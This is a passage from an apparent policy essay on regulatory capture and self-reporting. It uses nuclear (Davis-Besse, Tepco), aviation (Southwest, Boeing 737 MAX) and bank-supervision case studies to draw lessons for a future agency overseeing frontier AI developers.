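The resident inspectors had known about several warning signs. Boric acid collected in the building's air coolers so fast that FirstEnergy had to clean them 28 times in under three years, though they had seldom needed it before. Acid clogged the filters on the radiation monitors hundreds of times. A company official said that during a shutdown in 2000 he had shown one of the inspectors photographs of rust-colored acid on the lid. The inspector didn't remember them, but told GAO they wouldn't have seemed important and he would have expected the company to clean the lid before restarting. His colleague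 also said he would have relied on the company's plan to clean it.

This looks more like ignorance and misplaced trust than capture. The inspectors didn't know what the signs meant, and they didn't report them to specialists who might have known. The NRC also considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it sent fewer inspectors and asked fewer questions. This made it more likely to miss the evidence that would have changed its opinion, which is a risk in any version of responsive regulation.

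Rotation wouldn't have helped with this and could have made it worse. Between 1995 and mid-1998, the Davis-Besse reactor leaked at most about 0.06 gallons a minute from unidentified sources. After a repair in 1999, it leaked between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons a minute. That was still far below the legal limit of one gallon, so it would worry only someone who remembered the reactor's normal rate. The closest equivalent in AI might be a model that stays within every limit but behaves differently from the developer's earlier models.

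### The price of misleading the NRC

The NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest ever. The legal maximum for the main violation was about $75 million, but the agency explained in its *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005) that it chose $5 million for that violation partly because the long shutdown had already cost the company so much. FirstEnergy also agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. One former employee was later sentenced to four months of home confinement, according to the Justice Department's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008).

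The shutdown and the preparations for restart cost about $640 million, around 19 times as much as the two corporate penalties together. Misleading the NRC to keep running for a few more months therefore turned out very badly for FirstEnergy financially, but the company didn't know about the hole when it wrote the letters. For more than a decade it had put off alterations that would have made the lid easier to inspect, mainly because of the cost. A firm requirement to inspect would probably have done more here than larger fines for concealment.

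### How Tepco hid cracks from its regulator

Tokyo Electric Power (Tepco), Japan's largest utility, hid faults it knew about at its nuclear plants. In 2002 the company reviewed 29 suspect cases at three plants and found improper conduct in 16, which it listed in *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified*. Many involved cracks in the shroud, a steel cylinder around the reactor core. Several times, the English version of an inspection report mentioned the cracks but the Japanese version omitted them. In one case, workers fitted four clamps to a cracked pipe and painted the clamps black to hide them. In another, Tepco used a metal plate to hide cracks during a government inspection.

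An employee of a General Electric subsidiary that inspected Tepco's plants reported the falsification to the government on July 3, 2000, in a letter that gave his real name and address. According to The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002), officials asked Tepco the next day to check for irregular reports, and the company replied within hours that it couldn't confirm any. The officials inspected the reactor in September and found nothing. On December 25 they asked Tepco to look again and sent it the informant's documents, including his name and signature.

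The officials had asked Tepco, the company under suspicion, to investigate itself. *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal*, an article in the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, cites a source who said that the ministry didn't ask General Electric about the allegations until November 2001. The agency later said, in remarks quoted in the newsletter of the anti-nuclear campaign group NIRS, that it took two years because it needed time to protect the whistleblower and wasn't sure it had the right to investigate. The first reason is hard to accept, because the agency had given Tepco the whistleblower's name.

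The agency and Tepco made the affair public on August 29, 2002. Tepco's president and several other executives resigned, and the company had to shut five reactors for inspection, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Cracks in Japan's energy sector* reported. Investigators then found that employees of Tepco and the manufacturer Hitachi had rigged tests at a Fukushima reactor, which faced a one-year suspension. So many reactors stopped for new checks that Tokyo's electricity supply neared a crisis by summer 2003, according to Hanaoka's *Social acceptance of nuclear power generation*.

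This didn't bring out everything. Tepco later admitted to falsifying more data, including a faked 1992 test of an emergency cooling pump. The company would probably escape punishment because the offences were too old, according to an Associated Press report in Dawn, *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants*. A confession during a scandal may cover only what investigators are likely to find anyway. An AI agency could reduce penalties for past faults that a developer discloses by a fixed date, and impose full penalties for any that come out afterwards.

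### Fukushima and the fear of a shutdown

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three of its reactors melted down. The cracks Tepco had hidden didn't cause the disaster. But in July 2012 a commission appointed by the Japanese parliament and led by the scientist Kiyoshi Kurokawa concluded that the disaster was man-made, the result of collusion between the government, the regulators and Tepco. The commission described the regulators as captives of the industry. The companies knew much more than the officials and used this to delay or weaken new rules. According to the commission, Tepco and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off all power at the plant, yet the regulators didn't make the company act.

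Tepco gave its own explanation in a reform plan that October. The company wrote of a "latent fear" that it would have to close plants until it had put stronger safety measures in place, as quoted in Yahoo News' *Fukushima operator admits downplaying tsunami risk* (2012). Tepco had reason to sound contrite by then, but the admission was embarrassing enough to be believable. The threat of the top sanction can therefore discourage a company from admitting a problem or even from fixing one.

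A severe top sanction makes firms cooperate only if they expect concealment, rather than honesty, to trigger it. A nuclear regulator can't let a dangerous reactor keep running to reward its operator for reporting the danger, and an AI agency couldn't let a developer release a dangerous model for that reason either. But the agency could promise to lift its restriction on release as soon as an honest developer had fixed the fault, and to add a fixed further delay for a developer that had hidden it.

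### Why the American agency acted and the Japanese one didn't

At both Peach Bottom and Tepco, the crucial information came from people who worked for General Electric, who were inside the plant but whose careers didn't depend on the utility's managers. The NRC closed Peach Bottom seven days after it received the information, while the Japanese public waited almost 26 months to be told. At Davis-Besse nobody came forward, and the corrosion continued for at least four years. An AI agency would benefit from relationships with the contractors and outside evaluators who work inside developers, as well as with the developers' own staff.

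The top sanction, closing a plant, was also easier to use in the United States. The country had about a hundred reactors, so closing one plant was an inconvenience. Tepco supplied Tokyo, and closing its reactors put the capital's electricity at risk. Japan still closed them once the scandal was public, so the sanction was usable despite that risk. Even the NRC had ordered only one operating plant, Peach Bottom, to shut down in the 28 years to 2004, though its draft order for Davis-Besse got FirstEnergy to stop six weeks earlier than it had wanted.

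The Japanese agency belonged to the ministry that also promoted nuclear power, so a scandal would have damaged the ministry's own policy. The industry also had political allies. A government report found that at least 87 percent of the executives at Tepco and eight other utilities had given money to the ruling party in 2001, in amounts that matched their rank. In the United States, the NRC is a separate commission, though it gets most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates.

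Japan created an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority after Fukushima. *Japanese nuclear plant operator fabricated seismic risk data* (Timmer, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the agency halted its review of two reactors at the Hamaoka plant because the operator had made up earthquake data. A whistleblower had alerted the agency in February 2025. The agency acted more firmly than its predecessor had, but its independence did not stop the operator from making up data.

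Outsiders also watched the American agency more closely. After Davis-Besse, the inspector general and GAO both published detailed criticism of the NRC, and the commission had to defend itself in writing. This scrutiny didn't prevent the NRC's mistake, but it made the mistake much harder to hide. In Japan, only the ministry, the company and the whistleblower knew about the allegations for most of the two years, so officials had little reason to hurry.

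In both countries, an accident at one utility would have hurt the others, so their shared interest in avoiding accidents doesn't explain the difference. An industry can protect its reputation by preventing faults or by hiding them, and hiding them costs less as long as they stay hidden. INPO gave American utilities a way to criticize each other, and the NRC made it risky to ignore the criticism.

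Frontier developers have the same reason to fear an accident at a rival, but they would find it harder to copy INPO. Most American utilities in the 1980s had a regional monopoly and lost little by showing a neighbor their mistakes. AI developers would expose their weaknesses, and perhaps their methods, to direct competitors. They would probably accept inspectors from an independent body much more readily than inspectors lent by a competitor.

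## Aviation: protected self-reports, Southwest Airlines and Boeing

American airlines compete much harder than nuclear utilities did, yet aviation workers send the government tens of thousands of reports a year about mistakes, including their own. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which relies on these reports, also produced two of the best-documented cases of an agency getting too close to a company. In 2007 an FAA supervisor let Southwest Airlines keep flying aircraft that had missed inspections for cracks. The agency also relied on Boeing's own employees to approve much of the 737 MAX, and 346 people died when two of the aircraft crashed. Much of the difference between the reporting system and these two cases is in who receives a report and who decides what to do about it.

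### Who reports what to whom

The FAA started a reporting scheme in 1975 and received no reports in six months. According to the pilots' association AOPA, a pilots' union told the agency that people wouldn't report if the reports went to the FAA. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over in 1976 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants and mechanics write to NASA about anything they think endangered safety. NASA removes the identifying details, publishes the reports in a database and alerts the FAA to hazards.

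NASA doesn't tell the FAA who reported a violation. If the FAA discovers the violation some other way, it waives the penalty for a person who can prove they reported it. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists conditions for the waiver, such as sending the report within 10 days and having no violation on record in the previous five years. Deliberate violations don't qualify, and NASA passes reports of accidents to investigators.

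Many airlines also have an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which employees report safety problems to the airline. A committee with members from the airline, the employees' union and the FAA decides whether to accept each report and how to fix the problem. Acceptance protects the employee from FAA penalties and from company discipline based on the report, unless the employee committed a crime or intentionally disregarded safety. One example in the FAA's guidance is a first officer who claimed to have inspected the aircraft but hadn't checked the top of the wing for ice. Under a 2018 law, reproduced in the FAA's *Acceptance of Voluntarily Provided Safety Information*, the committee has to presume that an employee's report qualifies.

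Through the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, companies report their own violations to the FAA inspector who oversees them. The FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024) promises no penalty if the company meets five conditions. It must report the violation within 24 hours of discovering it and before the FAA finds out, and must stop it immediately. The violation can't be reckless or intentional, and it can't cast doubt on whether the company is fit to operate. The company must also propose a lasting fix and later audit whether it worked. If the FAA rejects the report, it can use everything in it as evidence.

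| | ASRS | ASAP | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Individuals | Airline employees | Companies |
| **Who receives it** | NASA | The airline, then a joint committee | The company's FAA inspector |
| **Protection** | FAA waives the penalty | No FAA penalty or company discipline based on the report | No FAA penalty |
| **What forfeits it** | Deliberate violations, accidents, late reports, a recent violation | Crimes, intentional disregard for safety | Late reports, reckless or intentional violations, failure to stop or repair the fault |

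The ASAP committee is the closest of these arrangements to tripartism, but its third party represents employees, not passengers. In 2006 a running engine pulled in and killed a contract mechanic in El Paso while two pilots were helping him look for an oil leak. The committee accepted the pilots' report of the accident. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits* (2009) explains that the FAA's member of the committee had been a pilot for the same airline, and later gave the airline confidential information about an inspector's complaint over the case. The pilots received warning letters. The FAA already knew about the death, so it gained little by protecting the pilots who reported it.

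The unions can also withdraw from the programs. Pilots at American, Comair, US Airways and Delta all did so for a time because they disagreed with how the airlines treated people who had reported. Some pilots considered even extra simulator training a punishment. An AI agency that promised employees protection would similarly need to say in advance whether a developer could retrain or reassign someone after a report.

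### What the number of reports shows

NASA received 91,970 reports in 2016 and had issued more than 6,350 alerts by 2017, according to NASA (2017). The program's director told NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, that NASA had not revealed any reporter's identity in its first million reports. She also said the reports led to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. Companies were making more than 100 voluntary disclosures a month by 2008.

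These figures show that people trust the programs enough to use them, but it's harder to say how many accidents the programs have prevented, because jet engines, better simulators and warnings of nearby terrain also made flying safer. After the Southwest scandal, the transport secretary appointed a panel to review the FAA. The panel's report, *Managing Risks in Civil Aviation* (Stimpson, Babbitt and colleagues, 2008), found almost unanimous support for voluntary reporting among the people interviewed. Many of them worked for airlines that benefit from the protection, but the panel also had a good argument of its own. Accidents had become so rare that the FAA could learn little more from them, and often only the people involved knew about the smaller failures that might lead to the next one.

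Stimpson and colleagues also warned against using the number of disclosures to judge an airline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one airline has 100 faults and reports 90 percent of them, while another has 300 and reports 30 percent. Both would file 90 reports. The panel recommended that the FAA look closely at any airline that rewards its executives for reducing reports, because staff may respond by withholding them. An AI agency would need an independent measure of a developer's faults, such as repeated tests, to tell whether a fall in reports meant fewer faults or less reporting.

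Employees' trust was also easily damaged. Some airlines told the panel that ASAP reports dropped substantially after Congress held hearings on Southwest, though reporting across the industry had nearly recovered by September 2008. The employees who stopped reporting had done nothing wrong in the Southwest case, but they seem to have worried that a scandal over leniency to a company would make the FAA harsher with them.

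### Southwest's missed inspections

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later ordered airlines to check older 737s for cracks every 4,500 flights. On March 15, 2007, Southwest told the FAA's principal maintenance inspector, who oversaw its maintenance, that it had missed some of these checks. Both the airline and the inspector had a duty to ground the affected aircraft at once, but neither did, according to *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs* (Scovel, 2008), testimony by the transport department's inspector general.

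The supervisor encouraged Southwest to file a voluntary disclosure, which would spare it any penalty. The airline filed one on March 19 and stated that it had stopped flying the aircraft, but it kept flying them until March 23 with the supervisor's permission. The aircraft made 1,451 flights after Southwest first told the FAA, carrying an estimated 145,000 passengers. Some of the aircraft stopped several times at airports where Southwest could have inspected them. When Southwest inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in five. Altogether, 46 aircraft had made about 60,000 flights without the required inspections, over as long as nine months.

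Southwest's chief executive defended the airline in a company statement, saying it had reported the problem itself, had already completed over 99 percent of the inspections in question, and had re-inspected the aircraft within 10 days. Self-reporting did bring the missed checks to the FAA's attention. But the program was supposed to reward companies for both reporting a violation and stopping it, and Southwest got the reward after only reporting it.

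It also wasn't the first such disclosure. Southwest broke four safety orders a total of eight times between December 2006 and March 2008, and the FAA accepted five of these cases as voluntary disclosures. To prevent more missed crack inspections, the airline proposed hiring one more person and reminding staff to read the orders carefully. The supervisor accepted this and closed the case within weeks. Every five years, the FAA was supposed to examine how Southwest kept track of safety orders, but it hadn't done so since 1999.

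The supervisor later admitted that he should have grounded the aircraft, but said he had feared the political consequences for the FAA. That explanation is closer to the wish to avoid conflict that Ayres and Braithwaite described than to a bribe or a promised job. There were also personal ties. In 2006 an inspector who reported to the supervisor left to join Southwest, and within two weeks he was managing the airline's voluntary disclosures and its dealings with the FAA.

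An FAA inspector had raised concerns about Southwest since 2003. On March 22, 2007, an inspector saw a mechanic in Chicago repairing a crack in an aircraft that the inspector thought the airline had grounded. After one of the inspectors complained, someone made a vague anonymous accusation against him, and the FAA took him off inspections for five months. The office manager said the inspectors' supervisor had attributed the accusation to someone at Southwest. An internal review concluded in April 2007 that the supervisor had knowingly let the aircraft fly, but the FAA moved him to another office and didn't begin enforcement against Southwest until November. Two inspectors took the matter to Congress, which held a hearing in April 2008.

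The FAA had already proposed a $10.2 million fine in March 2008. AviationPros' *FAA Settles Southwest Airlines Civil Penalty for $7.5 Million* reports that the FAA settled a year later for that amount, which would double to $15 million if Southwest failed to make specified safety improvements. FlightGlobal reported 13 such improvements, due over the following year. This was a sensible penalty for a company that had promised repairs before, because it gave Southwest a large financial reason to finish them. AVweb reported that a later audit found the airline had made more than 150,000 flights in second-hand aircraft that didn't meet American standards, and criticized the FAA for accepting Southwest's claim that the risks were low.

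Many people also accused the FAA of overreacting. After the hearing, the agency checked other airlines, and American grounded more than 350 aircraft because it expected enforcement action over a different safety order. The airline cancelled 3,100 flights in four days, affecting over 250,000 passengers. American and the FAA resolved the dispute in five days once they gave it their full attention. Stimpson and colleagues therefore recommended that inspectors check an airline's work before the deadline if the airline asks, so that a disagreement over wording doesn't end in a grounding. An AI agency could do the same by reviewing a developer's safety tests well before the planned release.

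### Rotation and what the FAA forgot

The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) recommended that the FAA rotate its supervising inspectors. The FAA refused because inspectors would have to move house. It estimated that moving them every three years would cost $12 million a year for the principal inspectors alone and $129.3 million for all flight inspectors. Stimpson and colleagues also opposed compulsory rotation and proposed that outside teams review any office that had kept the same managers for several years. An agency with five AI developers, most of them based around San Francisco, could rotate staff far more cheaply.

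The FAA did agree to bar former inspectors, for two years after leaving, from representing an airline they had inspected, and to require a second manager's signature on each disclosure. But a second signature is only useful if the manager has something to check, and 77 of 110 sampled disclosures had no details of any follow-up inspection, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Further Actions Are Needed To Improve FAA's Oversight* (2014). Three of the ten airlines in the audit hadn't carried out the self-audits they had promised, and most FAA offices didn't routinely read such audits.

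The same audit complicates the case for rotation. At four of the ten FAA offices, a principal inspector had changed three times in three years, mostly without any policy of rotation. Inspectors usually relied on memory to recognize repeated violations because the disclosure forms had no space for the underlying cause, so new inspectors could not learn it from the files. One new inspector accepted three reports of flights with too few flight attendants before discovering that the FAA had already accepted nine similar ones.

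### How Boeing's staff certified the 737 MAX

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the FAA must certify the design. The agency has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it has long delegated some of the work to manufacturers' employees. At Boeing, these employees used to deal directly with FAA engineers, but from 2009 they belonged to a unit that Boeing managed. The unit had about 1,500 members, and only a few dozen FAA staff oversaw it. Boeing paid the members and controlled their careers, much as the plants in Gujarat had chosen and paid their auditors.

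The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some maneuvers they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. Boeing first designed the software to act only in unusual high-speed maneuvers. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. A single faulty sensor could now set it off during an ordinary climb.

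Boeing told some of the FAA's certification staff about the change, but not the separate FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed. That group believed MCAS worked only at high speed and agreed to leave it out of its training report, so the pilots' manuals didn't explain it either. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator sessions.

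A 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, and another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed in March 2019, both after faulty sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and relied on pilots to follow new instructions. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

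In 2021 Boeing admitted in an agreement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion, which included a criminal penalty of $243.6 million but was mostly compensation to airlines. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury later acquitted him. The House transportation committee, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy, and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. It found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator, a delay Boeing considered catastrophic. It also found that members of the certification unit knew this and didn't tell the FAA.

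The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the unit members who replied said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. So the company had put people in a position where doing their duty to inform the FAA could damage their careers. FAA managers also sometimes sided with Boeing against their own engineers.

Capture in this case began with the law as much as with any official. Congress, with the industry's support, had pressed the FAA for years to delegate more. The 2018 law that protected employees' reports also extended delegation, weeks before the first crash. Delegation was hard to avoid, and it had coincided with decades of improving safety. The arrangement failed when the FAA no longer knew enough to notice what Boeing had left out. In late 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the unit's members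 and made it an offence to interfere with their work.

### The production cap

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Boeing's factory workers had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that held it. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's training and supervision. It also found that the FAA had failed to make Boeing correct recurring faults, much as the agency had failed with Southwest.

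The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day. On January 24 it set out how airlines could return them to service and refused to let Boeing increase 737 MAX production, which effectively capped output at 38 a month. It also sent more inspectors to the factories and audited the production line. The New York Times reported that Boeing failed 33 of the audit's 89 checks. In October 2025 the agency raised the cap to 42. Boeing has planned further increases, each adding about five aircraft to the monthly rate, and each needs the FAA's agreement.

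It's difficult to measure how much the cap itself improved quality. Boeing built far fewer than 38 a month for most of 2024, partly because it slowed down to fix problems and partly because its machinists went on strike for seven weeks. The cap didn't limit production until around May 2025. But it probably influenced Boeing before that, because the company needed higher output to recover from years of losses and knew it would have to satisfy the FAA first.

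The FAA couldn't credibly have threatened to close Boeing's factories for long. Airbus, the only other large maker of such aircraft, already had many years of orders to fill, so airlines could not simply have switched. Prosecutors faced a similar problem. They decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken its 2021 agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. In 2025 prosecutors dropped the case in return for further payments and promises, which avoided a conviction that could have endangered Boeing's government contracts.

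The cap put real pressure on Boeing because it blocked growth the company badly wanted. It was also mild enough for the FAA to use, since existing aircraft stayed in service and the FAA could relax the limit a few aircraft at a time. Airlines were still affected because they had to wait longer for new aircraft. For a frontier developer, the nearest equivalent might be a limit on the computing power it can use to serve a model. A regulator would need to verify that limit, which is harder than counting aircraft as they leave a factory.

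The FAA also gave back Boeing's authority in stages. It had stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAXs in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. This makes forgiveness less risky, because the FAA can compare its inspection results with Boeing's and see whether Boeing is missing faults.

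### Why employees' reports differ from company reports

Earlier that month the FAA had proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for hundreds of violations around the time of the door-plug accident. In one of them, a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the certification unit to approve a 737 MAX that didn't meet standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. The fine was less than half an hour of Boeing's revenue, so it can hardly have deterred the company, but it showed unit members that the FAA would take their complaints seriously.

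Boeing, like other manufacturers, could already disclose its own violations under the FAA's *AC 00-68* (2016). But a company reports its conclusions after managers and perhaps lawyers have considered them, while an employee can report a worry before anyone has decided whether it counts as a violation. A pilot also has a more direct interest in safety than an executive, because the pilot is on the aircraft. The advantage of a company's report is that only the company can change its procedures and pay for the repair.

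If the FAA first learns of a violation from an employee's ASAP report, it may still accept a voluntary disclosure from the airline. The airline therefore has less reason to discourage its staff from reporting, and once an FAA official has seen an employee's report, the airline has little to gain from staying silent. An AI agency could copy this rule with very little effort.

The protection for individuals would be harder to copy. The FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, so its promise not to do so is valuable to pilots. AI engineers have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear their employer, so they would need protection from dismissal and from lawsuits over confidentiality. NASA can also hide one pilot among many thousands who fly the same routes. If only six people at a developer worked on a dangerous-capability test, colleagues could probably guess who reported it even with the name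 removed.

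## Bank supervision: dedicated teams inside the largest firms

The officials who oversee the largest American banks rely less on people volunteering reports of faults, because they can demand any document the bank produces and they read its internal reports all year. Supervision is regulation by officials who have this kind of continuing access to a firm's internal information and wide discretion to act on it. Advocates of close oversight of frontier developers propose this model more often than any other. But access alone hasn't prevented disasters. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2019) reports that before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors had found underlying risks at the big banks but didn't always act on them.

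### How a team watches one bank

Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues (2015), in *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*, describe supervision from inside the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York Fed is one of twelve regional banks in the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, and it supervised most of the largest financial firms. In 2014 each of the largest firms had its own team of between 9 and 21 people, with an average of 13. About nine more people, on average, specialized in a particular risk, such as running out of cash.

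The head of the team deals with the bank's chief executive and board. Other members meet the finance chief, the heads of business lines and the internal auditors. They often ask several people the same question, because inconsistent answers can be a sign of trouble. They also ask open questions about recent decisions, such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?"

Between meetings, the team reads daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on the bank's performance and risks. It is especially interested in reports to senior managers and the board, since these show what they knew when they made a decision. Nobody can read all of this closely, so supervisors mostly look for changes and follow up with a special data request or a formal examination. About half of their work involves comparing several banks. In the yearly capital review, for example, the Fed could object to a bank's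 plan and restrict its dividends.

Team leaders may stay with a bank for at most five years, and at the largest firms they had stayed 2.3 years on average. The New York Fed was also moving its teams out of the banks' buildings. The teams had spent about 90 percent of their hours on site over the previous decade, but only about 55 percent in 2014. Remote access had made a desk at the bank less necessary, and the New York Fed wanted its staff to talk to each other more and think more independently. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, considered the same move. American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture* reported that the Comptroller dropped the plan in 2017 as impractical.

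### From confidential findings to public orders

Each bank gets a yearly rating from 1, the best, to 5. The public never sees it, but a poor rating can stop a bank from merging or opening branches, so executives care about it. Supervisors can also make informal observations, which don't require the bank to do anything. The stronger steps are, in order, written findings, agreements with the bank, and orders with legal force. Eisenbach and colleagues counted the actions that the New York Fed's largest firms received between January 2011 and November 2014. The counts are rounded to the nearest ten.

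| Action | What the bank has to do | Number | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter requiring attention | Fix a problem in a reasonable time | 1,340 | No |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | Fix an urgent or repeated problem at once | 160 | No |
| Memorandum of understanding or similar agreement | Carry out wider repairs, often under restrictions | 20 | No |
| Formal action, such as a cease and desist order | Comply or face fines and limits on its business | 20 | Usually |

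This looks very much like the enforcement pyramid, with 87 percent of actions at the bottom level and about 1 percent at the top. Supervisors can start at any level if the problem is serious enough. These figures can't show whether supervisors escalated when they should have, but the slow repairs give some reason for doubt. Findings that required immediate attention took an average of a year to close, and about 50 were still open at the end of the period, after an average of 1.8 years. Some repairs, such as replacing a bank's computer systems, do take that long. But a bank that sees an "immediate" deadline slip by a year or more is likely to take the next one less seriously.

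The Fed has severe sanctions that it can realistically use because, like the cap on Boeing's production, they punish a firm without removing it from the market. In 2018 it barred Wells Fargo, whose staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. The bank kept serving its customers but could not grow past that limit until the Fed lifted it in June 2025.

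### What Beim found at the New York Fed

In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to find out why the bank had failed to foresee the financial crisis. Beim could question anyone, on condition that the results stayed secret. This account of Beim's report comes from ProPublica's *Carmen Segarra's Secret Recordings from Inside New York Fed*.

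Beim found that examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, and that layers of internal review weakened what they wrote. Several staff thought supervisors had paid "excessive deference to banks". One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove that remark, and he refused. He later told ProPublica that staff had given long presentations on the risks building up before the crisis, but that none of the meetings ended with a decision to act.

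The people interviewed were criticizing their own employer in a report that nobody expected to publish, which makes them more believable than most witnesses. They may still have exaggerated how clearly they saw the crisis coming, as people interviewed after a disaster sometimes do. The report became public only because a government commission on the crisis released it among hundreds of other documents in 2011.

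Beim recommended hiring experts who would speak up, even if some of them were disruptive. The New York Fed hired more specialists, including the lawyer Carmen Segarra, whom it put on its team at Goldman Sachs in October 2011. It fired her seven months later. By then she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings.

### The Goldman Sachs recordings

One Friday afternoon in January 2012, Goldman told its supervisors about a deal with the Spanish bank Santander. Goldman would charge about $40 million to hold some of Santander's shares in its Brazilian business for a few years and then return them. This would help Santander meet a new capital requirement early. The deal closed that Sunday. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team, called the deal "legal but shady", but the New York Fed's general counsel warned him against claiming powers the Fed didn't have.

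The team questioned Goldman about the deal anyway. Afterwards one examiner worried that they had pushed too hard, and said "we don't want to discourage Goldman from disclosing these types of things". The remark fits both predictions about repeated dealings. Goldman had to answer any question the supervisors asked, so in one sense the examiner wanted to go easy on the bank in return for information it already owed them. But supervisors can't ask about a deal they haven't heard of, and a bank that regretted volunteering this one might have waited longer next time. The examiner didn't consider how little this disclosure was worth, since it arrived two days before the deal closed.

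The team then discussed sending a letter that would express concern without requiring anything. The recordings don't make clear whether the team sent one. Silva thought the questioning had been enough of a warning, because Goldman's executives had seemed very nervous.

Segarra examined Goldman's rules on conflicts of interest and concluded that the bank had no policy that met the Fed's guidance. Another examiner confirmed to ProPublica that specialists from the other bank teams had agreed. Silva pressed her to change her conclusion, because the bank's code of conduct had a section on conflicts and the New York Fed's lawyers thought that counted as a policy. She refused to change her findings but offered to let her superiors overrule her once she had submitted them. Silva fired her a week later.

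The New York Fed said it dismissed Segarra solely for her performance, and some colleagues had found her abrasive. A judge threw out her lawsuit without ruling on whether she was right. Goldman pointed out that she had applied to it for jobs. Two former or current examiners told ProPublica that the code of conduct would not have met the guidance, though reasonable people could disagree about whether a weak policy counts as having one. The recordings are better evidence of how the team made decisions than of whether Segarra deserved to lose her job. Her manager advised her to be less "conclusory" and to use the word "definitely" only when others agreed, which is nearly the opposite of what Beim had recommended.

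The New York Fed's team at JPMorgan also had problems. In 2014 the Fed's inspector general reported that the New York Fed had marked a JPMorgan trading unit for examination years before the unit lost more than $6 billion in 2012, but had never carried out the examinations. The team had lost much of its knowledge in a burst of staff turnover, so the case is also evidence against rotating a whole team at once.

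### Missing records at the OCC

GAO later reviewed how well the OCC protected itself against capture. The agency already had several of the usual safeguards, including moving the lead examiners of large banks every five years and having other staff review findings before they became final (GAO, *Big Bank Regulators at Risk of Influence*, 2019). But GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) found that examiners didn't have to record the discussions that led them to issue or drop a finding, or the conversations with bankers that influenced them. They also had to delete drafts of key documents. If a manager softened a finding after a call from the bank, an auditor might find no trace of it. When the OCC assessed its own risk of capture, it looked only at the tone of its press coverage and how often staff rotated.

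GAO looked for weaknesses that would allow capture and did not show that capture had happened. The OCC agreed with only one of the nine recommendations and disagreed with five, but it eventually carried out seven. Since 2022, examiners have had to record why a proposed finding didn't reach the final letter to the bank. This requirement adds little work and would have helped in the dispute over Goldman's policy, because both Segarra's conclusion and the reason for rejecting it would have been on file.

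Two recommendations were still open when GAO last updated its review. The OCC had not started checking for conflicts of interest before assigning people to an examination, and it refused to track the informal recommendations its examiners make to banks. The OCC argued that banks don't have to act on these, so there is nothing to follow up. GAO worried that an examiner could use an informal recommendation when the bank deserved a formal finding.

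### Two examiners for the same bank

Recordings and interviews come from a few teams at a few banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares examiners on a much larger scale. The comparison is possible because a 1994 federal law, meant to reduce paperwork, has federal and state examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. The turns follow a fixed schedule, so federal examiners don't systematically arrive when a bank is in worse shape.

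Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners at the same banks. State examiners were also more likely to raise ratings, which partly cancelled the federal downgrades. The gap in ratings was largest for the quality of management, where examiners rely most on judgment. Under federal examiners, banks admitted to more bad loans and held more capital. Some of these changes started shortly before the federal examiners were due, so banks seem to have known which examiners were stricter.

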